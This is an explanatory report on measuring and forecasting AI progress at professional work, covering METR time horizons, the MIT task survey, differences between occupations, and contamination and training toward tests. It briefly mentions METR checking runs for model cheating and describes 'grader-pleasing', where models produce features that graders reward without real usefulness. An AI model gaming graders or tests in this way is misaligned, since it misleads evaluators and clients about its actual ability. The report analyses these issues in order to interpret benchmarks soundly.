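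Raters also estimated how long each task takes, and errors in those estimates would flatten the slope too. Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect and found that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to flatten the much steeper slope from METR's tasks to match their own. Poor time estimates alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

Longer projects were also no harder for models in the July results of the Remote Labor Index, where projects required finished files. This suggests that the flat slope is not due only to short text answers.

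AI can improve suddenly on individual tasks even when the slope is flat. For example, if each model generation took AI from complete failure to complete success on ten of 100 tasks, and those ten were spread evenly across task lengths, average success would rise by ten points a generation at every length. The people who do those ten tasks would experience a crashing wave, but the survey would show a rising tide because it averages across tasks.

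Mertens and colleagues argue that gradual progress makes AI less likely to take individual workers by surprise. Their data support gradual progress for tasks grouped by length, and AI also improved by similar amounts in most broad job groups. To test whether progress is gradual on individual tasks, researchers would have to give the same examples to many successive models, several times each. In the survey, each example went to only five of the 41 models.

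## Task length as a measure of ability, and whether it predicts professional work

METR rates each model by the length of software task it can complete, and that length has doubled every few months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people widely share the resulting chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. That conclusion assumes that longer work is harder for AI in other professions, as it is in software. The flat slope in the MIT survey is one reason to doubt this assumption.

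### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes four steps:

1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
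2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and text. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated.
3. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of human time.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If T is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is:

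ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₁₀(T / h)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two points imply that β, the slope relating success to task duration, is about −2.3.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. On tasks they complete, models are usually several times faster than people. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. An employee who knew the project might need much less time.

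A model with a two-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on two-hour tasks, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How quickly the horizon has doubled

The first four rows of the table come from METR's January 2026 release. The last row comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

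| Published | Basis | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Public models, with newer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

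Growth was faster after 2023 than before, but the table doesn't show that it is still speeding up. The November estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, longer than January's 89 days. The tasks changed between the two estimates, which can shift the result by about that much. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on METR's original tasks and 89 days on version 1.1, although the two sets of models also differed slightly.

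The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on the newer tasks. The best model in March 2025 reached about one hour, so the horizon has doubled nearly five times in 20 months, or about once every four months.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes on version 1.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so some of the fast growth since 2024 may have come from this easier range. That can't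 explain the later growth from one hour to 27 hours.

### How uncertain the horizons are

The estimates became less precise as models improved, because few tasks were hard enough to separate the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in January 2026, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks.

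Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her prediction was much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction but comes from different tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such gaps matter:

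- Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it really does. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

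In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. The level of the 80% horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a reanalysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### Whether longer professional work is harder for AI

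AI did no worse on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the Center for AI Safety declined to calculate a time horizon. A time horizon has no clear meaning unless success falls with project length.

The Center gave examples to show that task length was a poor guide. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person but are beyond current models. Some digital art and coding projects take a person hours, but models finish them in minutes.

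However, the index's results are still consistent with a gentle decline in success as projects get longer. Claude Fable 5 completed about 16% of projects acceptably. With the slope from the MIT survey, its success rate would fall to about 13% on projects ten times as long, a difference too small to detect with 38 accepted projects. Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope of −1.08 from METR's original data, which would reduce the rate to 6%, a drop that would be easier to detect. The mix of work could also hide an effect of length within each type of work, if longer projects involve more of the work that AI does well.

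In the MIT survey, success did fall with length, but the slope was only −0.27. Mertens and colleagues examined several explanations for the difference from METR:

- **Very short tasks.** METR includes tasks that take a person seconds, which models almost always complete. Without the shortest tasks, the slope in METR's data was still −0.99.
- **Errors in the time estimates.** Raters' estimates would typically have to be wrong by the implausible factor of 5.5 mentioned earlier.
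- **Combining different models.** A single curve for many models could be flatter than each model's own curve. But when the researchers fitted each model separately, few curves were much steeper, and none were as steep as METR's.
- **Combining different occupations.** The steepest slope for any broad job group was −0.39.
- **The nature of the tasks.** METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, such as finding a particular bug. The researchers consider this a potentially more important cause, but they did not test it directly.

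Computing and mathematical jobs in the survey had a slope of just −0.29, so the subject of the work can't be the whole explanation. The type of output may matter more. A METR task can require a working program, which a single mistake can break, whereas the survey asked only for a short written answer.

Relying on automatically checked tasks may also make AI progress look faster than it is on other work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on answers a computer can check. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that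 the November update added more open-ended tasks, on which models remained weaker.

Evidence from AI companies suggests that length does matter in some real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. That puts the 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

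At 80% success the gap looks even larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated METR horizon of 26.7 hours for September with central estimates for real work at two companies, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google estimate.

These ratios probably overstate how badly METR's measure fails. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on Epoch AI's general index, not measured by METR, and it describes the best model available at the time. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some requests at work may also be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% at any task length.

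If the 46% success rate and the 12-minute horizon at OpenAI describe similar models, they imply a slope of about −1.3. Task length would then affect success about as much in OpenAI's research as in METR's pooled data, and much more than in the survey. A software horizon may be a reasonable guide to the trend in technical work, though it overstates how long a real task AI can complete. It is a poor guide to work where length hardly affects success.

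### Why doubling times from different tests are not comparable

Mertens and colleagues calculated that the task length AI could handle in their survey doubled every 2.7 months, or about 82 days. METR's doubling time is slightly longer, at 89 days, but the two figures describe very different gains in success.

Suppose success on each test follows an equation of the same form as the survey's projection:

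ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + δR + β log₁₀(T)

R is a model's release date in years, δ is the yearly gain in log-odds, and α is a constant. Doubling the task length raises log₁₀(T) by 0.301, which lowers the log-odds by 0.301 × |β|. Progress adds δ each year, so the time needed to make up the loss is:

doubling time in years = 0.301 × |β| / δ

The next table applies this to three tests on which AI improves at the same rate, δ = 0.36. On each test, AI would go from completing a task 50% of the time to completing it 59% of the time in a year.

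| Slope | Source of the slope | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | MIT survey, all models | 2.7 months |
| −1.08 | METR's original data, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 11 months |
| −2.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons | 23 months |

When the slope is flat, a small rise in success corresponds to a large increase in task length, so the doubling time is short. The survey's curve for frontier models is slightly steeper but rises slightly faster over time, so it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 months.

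Success rose faster on METR's tasks than in the survey. With a slope of −1.08, the formula used in reverse converts an 89-day doubling time into a yearly gain of 1.34. At that rate, AI's success rate on a task would rise from 50% to 79% in a year, compared with 60% in the survey. With the steeper slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would rise to about 95%.

Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. But they still place their 2.7-month figure at the upper end of estimates of AI progress, and this comparison makes the survey's gains look faster than they were.

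A flat slope also makes the horizon hard to interpret. For a model released in August 2025, the survey's equation gives a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours (more than seven months of full-time work) and an 80% horizon of about two and a half minutes. Nearly all the tasks in the survey took between six minutes and five days, so both figures are outside the range of the data.

### What a 50% horizon implies about reliable work

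A client usually needs more than an even chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. In his model, each further minute of work, measured in human time, carries the same chance of a fatal mistake:

p = 0.5^(T / h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. If AI has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. Doubling the length of any task squares the success rate. This would make sense if models rarely recover from a mistake.

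Ord found that the model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer adjustable number. In February 2026 he changed his mind. A more flexible curve had fitted better for every model, as he explained in Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. That curve raises the exponent T/h to a power k:

p = 0.5^((T / h)^k)

With k = 1, the chance of failure per minute is constant, and with k below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k for AI were around 0.6. The table applies both versions to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column shows how much later the stricter horizon would reach a given length than the 50% horizon would, if the chance of failure is constant and horizons double every 3.6 months.

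| Success rate needed | Horizon if k = 1 | Horizon if k = 0.6 | Delay if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes | 10 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 22 months |

The choice of curve matters most when estimating how long a task AI can complete reliably. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the curve with k, but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

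People also do better on long tasks than a constant chance of failure would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant chance of failure, the success rate would halve every 1.5 hours, falling to 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his squaring rule.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

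The same kind of mixing could explain the apparent decline in AI's hourly chance of failure. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The overall success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, whereas squaring the one-hour rate would predict 25%. The hourly chance of failure seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

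Zhao proved that a horizon curve alone can't distinguish these cases, and used repeated runs to tell them apart. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If the chance of failure fell as a task went on, the two-hour attempt would succeed more than 41% of the time.

Zhao found no clear sign of such a decline in METR's data. For the five leading models on the original tasks, the chance of failure seemed to rise. The evidence for a rise was weaker on version 1.1, where none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people. The method assumes that a short task is like the first part of a long one. If long tasks are harder in other ways, the chance of failure could seem to rise even if it didn't change during any one task.

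None of these curves makes the constant-chance model fit results outside software. Given the MIT survey's 71% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks, the constant-chance model predicts 3% on tasks ten times as long, while the survey's fitted curve gives 64%. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as tasks got longer.

Most failures in that work probably come from problems such as a program the model can't operate or a design it can't judge, rather than from small risks that add up over a long project. Splitting a project into shorter pieces would do little to prevent these failures.

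## Differences in progress between occupations and kinds of work

AI scores higher in some fields than in others, but its scores can rise as fast in a low-scoring field as in the rest. To estimate when AI will reach a given standard in law or accounting, a forecaster needs to know how quickly scores in that field are rising, and most tests provide only one measurement for each profession.

### How a gap can widen and then close

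Suppose AI completes 80% of the tasks in one field and 20% in another, and its odds of success double every year in both. The table starts two years before AI reaches those percentages.

| Year | Stronger field | Weaker field | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.9% | 44.1 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 11.1% | 55.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 55.6 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 50% | 44.1 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 66.7% | 30.3 |

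Each year adds 0.69 to the log-odds in both fields, so progress is equally fast throughout. The gap in percentage points grows from year 0 to year 2 and then shrinks through year 5, so the weaker field can appear to be falling behind or catching up, depending on which of these periods is observed.

This happens because the gain in percentage points depends on the success rate, p. Mertens and colleagues show that the gain is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. The product is 0.16 at both 80% and 20%. From there, as success rates rise, the stronger field slows down and the weaker one speeds up.

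In this example, the weaker field stays four years behind the stronger one. The stronger field reaches 50% in year 0 and 80% in year 2, while the weaker field reaches them in years 4 and 6. The delay equals the gap in log-odds divided by the yearly gain in log-odds. A weaker field is catching up only if the delay gets shorter.

### Results by job family

The MIT survey divides its text tasks into 22 job families. The table shows ten of them, with results for all 41 models combined, including small and old ones.

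| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average task length | Success-duration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Education and libraries | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 |
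| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 3,955 | 57.4% | 14.1 hours | −0.18 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 |

Installation and repair has the highest success rate of all the job families, at 69%, and legal work has the lowest. The 69% covers only the written part of repair work, not physical tasks such as fixing a boiler.

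Task length explains some of the differences. Computing tasks take about six times as long as office tasks on average, which would account for roughly five of the eight points between them at the survey's overall slope for task length. By the same calculation, task length would account for only about two of the 19 points between legal work and repair.

The log-odds for the survey's frontier models rose by 0.41 a year. At that pace, the gap between legal work and repair equals a delay of about two years. Sampling error alone could change that estimate by half a year either way. The estimate also assumes that the gap is the same for frontier models as for the whole pool.

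The data give only weak support to Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that the slopes differ sharply between families. Eleven of the 22 families have a slope clearly below zero, but many of the others had too few ratings for a precise estimate. The legal slope, for example, could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5, a range that includes management's −0.28. If all the families shared a single slope, chance would produce this much variation about one time in ten.

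The survey also compares models released in 2025 with older ones on the same tasks. Performance improved by similar amounts in all but a few job families. This is the broadest direct evidence on whether gaps between professions are changing, and it suggests the gaps were fairly stable until August 2025.

The survey is less informative for small job families. If half of the 600 legal ratings were for newer models, the measured gain would have a margin of error of at least eight percentage points either way, about as large as the average gain. Because every family had a success rate between 50% and 69%, the survey also can't show how quickly AI improves at work it still almost always fails.

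### Scores in separate professions

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover many kinds of work, but neither has enough tasks of each kind to show a trend. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so a single task accounts for 20 percentage points of an occupation's score. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects in each of its 23 categories, and Claude Fable 5's 38 accepted projects average fewer than two per category.

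Results by file type draw on more tasks than results for individual occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better on plain-text GDPval tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. They caution that text-only tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others, so the file type may not be the cause. Still, a forecaster could rank occupations differently depending on which model's results they used.

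Mercor has separate tests for several professions and runs many of the same models on them. In late September 2026, its leaderboards included both Claude Opus 5 and its successor:

| | Banking, consulting and law | Accounting | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | 54.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | 61.8% | 67.6% |
| Gain in points | 7.7 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

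Scores improved least in software engineering, but each score has a margin of error of four to six points, so the differences between the gains may be due to chance. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, scores rose by nearly the same amount in accounting (4.6 points) and software (4.8 points). These figures don't show accounting falling behind software, but they cover only a few months and one company's models.

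Scores on different tests of the same profession can differ more than scores between professions. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives AI agents 50 tax assignments, each with a client's request and a set of files (the median is 30). An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate in October, at 10.8%. Opus 5.5 scored 9.2%, compared with 61.8% on Mercor's accounting test. The strict pass mark may explain much of that difference, so neither figure can represent accounting as a whole.

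### Whether checkable work improves faster

The most common explanation for uneven progress is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. It works best when a computer can do the scoring. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, so a developer can run millions of attempts at low cost. Legal strategies and research plans can't be scored that way, and their results may take months to appear.

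The speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics fits this explanation. It found no speed-up on another of its measures, WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of set-up, but it also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably.

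WeirdML complicates the explanation because a computer can score its results too. If progress on it really didn't speed up, then being easy to check isn't enough for progress to speed up, and developers also have to train models on that kind of problem.

The MIT survey doesn't fit the explanation well either. Computing had one of the lower success rates, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most families, even though AI developers were already using reinforcement learning heavily by 2025. The survey may have missed the effect because the models it tested gave short written answers and never ran code. Reinforcement learning could have made them much better at building software without making them much better at describing how to build it.

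Success also varies within technical work. The OpenAI agents that Udinmwen describes scored more than 50 points higher at checking training runs than at writing complex code for finished models, a gap that a single score for "software" would hide.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that rest on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

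The philosophy task tests a model's reasoning with fewer other possible causes of failure, since judging a short argument doesn't require operating a program, looking at a drawing or keeping track of a long project. But philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good, so a model may lose points either for reasoning badly or for disagreeing with the people who set the standard.

On the design task, models improved even though none of their designs was useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These findings seem to conflict, but a design may meet a minimum standard without being worth the staff's time to build. The threshold model predicts this pattern of improvement without useful output for work approaching an acceptance bar.

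Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Models lagged on judgment-based tasks, which are hard to score, but were improving on those too. METR's results can't show whether this lag is getting shorter, because phrases like "clearly below the bar" can't be converted to log-odds.

METR also had only a few judgment tasks, which makes future progress on them hard to predict (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Neither Faisal nor Newsroom America gives the total number of designs, and zero useful designs out of five would be much weaker evidence than zero out of 100.

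### Other reasons some fields lag

**Weak visual and software skills** hold AI back in design, engineering and video, as the Remote Labor Index showed. Some of this weakness comes from models not using abilities they already have. On GDPval, GPT-5 agents looked at images of their own files only 15% of the time, but this rose to 97% when Patwardhan and colleagues told them to check their work. This kind of gap can close quickly, although most of GPT-5's slide decks still had serious formatting errors.

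**Missing context** matters in work where nobody tells the AI what to look for. In one of Surge AI's tax assignments, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. GPT-6 Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time.

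In another assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs shows work in five states. The AI has to notice the log and realise that the company may owe tax elsewhere.

A computer could check both answers once someone had written down the right ones. The difficulty is noticing the problem, so tax work can combine easily checked calculations with judgments that nobody asked for. Classifying whole professions as either checkable or judgment-based hides this mixture.

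**Commercial priorities** are harder to separate from checkability, because developers have concentrated on code, which is both valuable and easy to score. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that developers have focused on video as well as code. Video therefore offers a partial test, since no program can decide whether a film is good. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 for something impressive to share with readers, and it produced a video with a twist ending from that one request. He judged the video as good as an expert could make with code alone.

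The video suggests that AI can improve quickly at work that is hard to score if developers give that work enough attention. The evidence is weak, though, because this is one video chosen for a blog post, and the reviewer had early access to the model.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A field that lags because developers have neglected it could catch up within a few model generations once they see a market, but one that lags because nobody can score the work cheaply could stay behind until developers find another way to train for it.

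### Whether lagging fields are catching up

The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design and multimedia work, so comparing it with GDPval gives a rough idea of how progress in visual work differs from progress in office work. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, log-odds rose by about 1.4 on the index and at most 2.2 on GDPval, so AI improved a great deal at visual work, but its performance there showed no sign of catching up with its performance on office work. AI improved at visual work again from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but we cannot tell whether it improved as much at office work without GDPval win rates for those two models.

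One estimate suggests the gaps are widening. Faisal reports that, by Naam's count, the gap between the abilities assumed in forecasts and those measured in real work has roughly tripled since June. That increase partly reflects how fast the forecasts were rising. Measurements of both kinds of work on the same scale would be stronger evidence.

Mollick's experiments suggest the opposite. He asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before the business launched, so the experiment didn't test whether it would make money. The model estimated the chance of success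 at 20% to 40%.

Mollick also asked Fable for an engaging website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks by Mollick and by other AI models found no major factual errors. The first version was accurate but dull, with 15 weeks of material and tests. After he complained, Fable made a childish game in which the reader rang bells. It also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them.

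Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had found none of them itself. An expert using the model as an assistant would lose little time to such faults, but if the model had done the whole job alone, the client would have received the dull version.

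## Training toward the tests, leaked tasks and unreliable graders

Comparisons between fields or model generations assume that a test measures the same thing each time. But even if the tasks never change, scores can rise faster than ability at work, for three main reasons:

- **Contamination:** test tasks, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model then does better on those tasks than on equally hard new ones.
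- **Target training:** a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a test, without using the test items themselves. The model may learn the work, but it also gets used to the test's format and grading.
- **Grader-pleasing:** a model produces deliverables with features that graders reward but that make them no more useful to a client.

| Problem | Likely effect on the trend | Evidence that would reveal it |
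|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A jump after the tasks become public, then a plateau | Better scores on public tasks than on equally hard private ones |
| Target training | A jump when developers adopt it, with smaller gains from each further batch of tasks | Little gain on work unlike the test |
| Grader-pleasing | Scores that overstate quality more and more | A growing gap between the usual grader and people who inspect or use the work |

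Training toward the tests, leaked tasks and unreliable graders usually make progress look too fast, so automation dates forecast from the scores come out too early. The opposite can happen if one of these problems inflated older models' scores more than newer models' scores.

### How much of each test is public

Brand and Burnham listed how many tasks each test had made public by early 2026:

| Test | Tasks | Public |
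|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 10 |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 220 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 480 |

The public GDPval requests and files have been online since September 2025. Seeing a request in advance helps a model less than seeing the grading criteria, which show what the judge will look for. Mercor describes all 240 tasks and rubrics in the current version of APEX-Agents as open-source, but later on the same web page it describes the full set as private.

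Keeping tasks private also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. *Position* (2025), which recommends AI competitions as a model for testing, argues that reproducibility and robustness may fundamentally conflict. Mercor's compromise in an earlier test, described in *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), is to score models on private cases and publish separate examples that don't count toward the score.

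### Leaked tasks

SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software, is a documented case of contamination, where test tasks end up in training data. *The Benchmark You Crammed For*, a blog post on AI testing, cites an OpenAI audit as independent evidence of the problem. Models could also train on the public tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents, but the tasks being public doesn't show that any model has.

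A partial leak could substantially distort the trend in scores. Suppose a model would pass 60% of 220 tasks without a leak, but 50 of the tasks leaked and it learned to pass those every time. Its score would be 69%. The next model couldn't gain those nine points again, so the trend would rise sharply and then flatten.

Choosing models by their test scores can also inflate those scores, even if developers don't train on the test. According to the course that includes RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, benchmark scores guide every training decision, including which version of a model to release. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of several similar versions will sometimes pick one that was lucky on that test.

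### WorkFactory and other training sets

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, describe a training set of 112,686 professional tasks from 612 occupations. It came out in October 2026 and is about five times as large as any of the five similar collections they list. AI models did most of the construction:

1. **Choose the work.** Models proposed about 120,000 assignments, based on lists of occupations, documented skills and real deliverables from the web.
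2. **Plan backwards.** Starting from the finished deliverable, a model listed the calculations and judgments behind it and the information each one needed.
3. **Build the files.** Another model found suitable documents or wrote new ones.
4. **Test and repair.** A model attempted the task and reported anything that made it impossible. Another then edited the files, up to three times.
5. **Record a strong model at work.** GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did each task, and smaller models trained to imitate its steps.

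In one task, a company has to choose among four suppliers of shipping cartons. The trial attempt showed that one quotation didn't state whether freight cost extra. The repair added a charge of $0.15 per carton, but the model still had to compare the costs.

The researchers trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the recordings. The table shows scores before and after:

| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 (Elo) | JobBench | Workspace-Bench | OmegaUse-OfficeVal |
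|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 661 → 1375 | 4.7 → 39.9 | 26.9 → 51.3 | 1.7 → 11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 879 → 1565 | 28.9 → 62.4 | 47.1 → 56.5 | 7.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 975 → 1612 | 37.8 → 63.1 | 49.4 → 59.2 | 10.2 → 26.6 |

The trained 27B model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests, although its 24-point lead on GDPval-AA is about the size of the method's typical error.

Zeng and colleagues compared their training tasks with the test tasks by wording, meaning and exact file matches, reviewed the suspicious pairs by hand, and found no reuse. WorkFactory is therefore an example of training toward the tests with no known contamination. Its training still closely resembles GDPval-AA, because GLM-5.3 did 83% of the training tasks in Stirrup, the scaffold that GDPval-AA uses.

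The trained 35B model did about as well on the other three tests, which ran in Claude Code, as other models with similar GDPval-AA ratings. It beat both Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on JobBench and Workspace-Bench and scored between them on OmegaUse-OfficeVal. The models should have done poorly on all three tests if they had mainly learned to use Stirrup. But all four tests cover professional work on a computer, and some of the training in Claude Code may also have helped.

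The gains shrank quickly as the training set grew. For the 35B model, the first 5,000 tasks added 447 Elo points, while growing the set from 75,000 to 110,000 tasks added 13. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the months when developers adopted this kind of training could mistake a one-time gain for a lasting rate of progress.

The experiment also shows weaker models catching up with a stronger one, not an advance at the frontier. None of the trained models beat GLM-5.3 on any of the four tests. With a weaker teacher and the same 30,000 tasks, the 35B model reached 1248 instead of 1483.

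Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a stronger one to imitate. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, report that training an open model on 874 practice tasks nearly doubled its pass rate on APEX-Agents, from 3.8%, and tripled its pass rate in corporate law. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, report that another open model took first place in law after training on almost 2,000 tasks.

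Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a similar run on a larger model, whose pass rate rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. The 1,928 training tasks had the "same shape" as the test tasks but shared none of their prompts or simulated companies.

### Whether the gains carry over to other work

Training on realistic work also teaches models to do that work. If practising on some contracts makes a model better at contracts in general, its higher score reflects real progress. Training toward a test distorts a forecast only to the extent that the gains don't carry over to work outside the test.

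Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the second of Mercor's trained models on three other tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins plus ties | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| Toolathlon, work across many software tools | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| APEX, professional tasks without tools | 52.5% | 58.2% |

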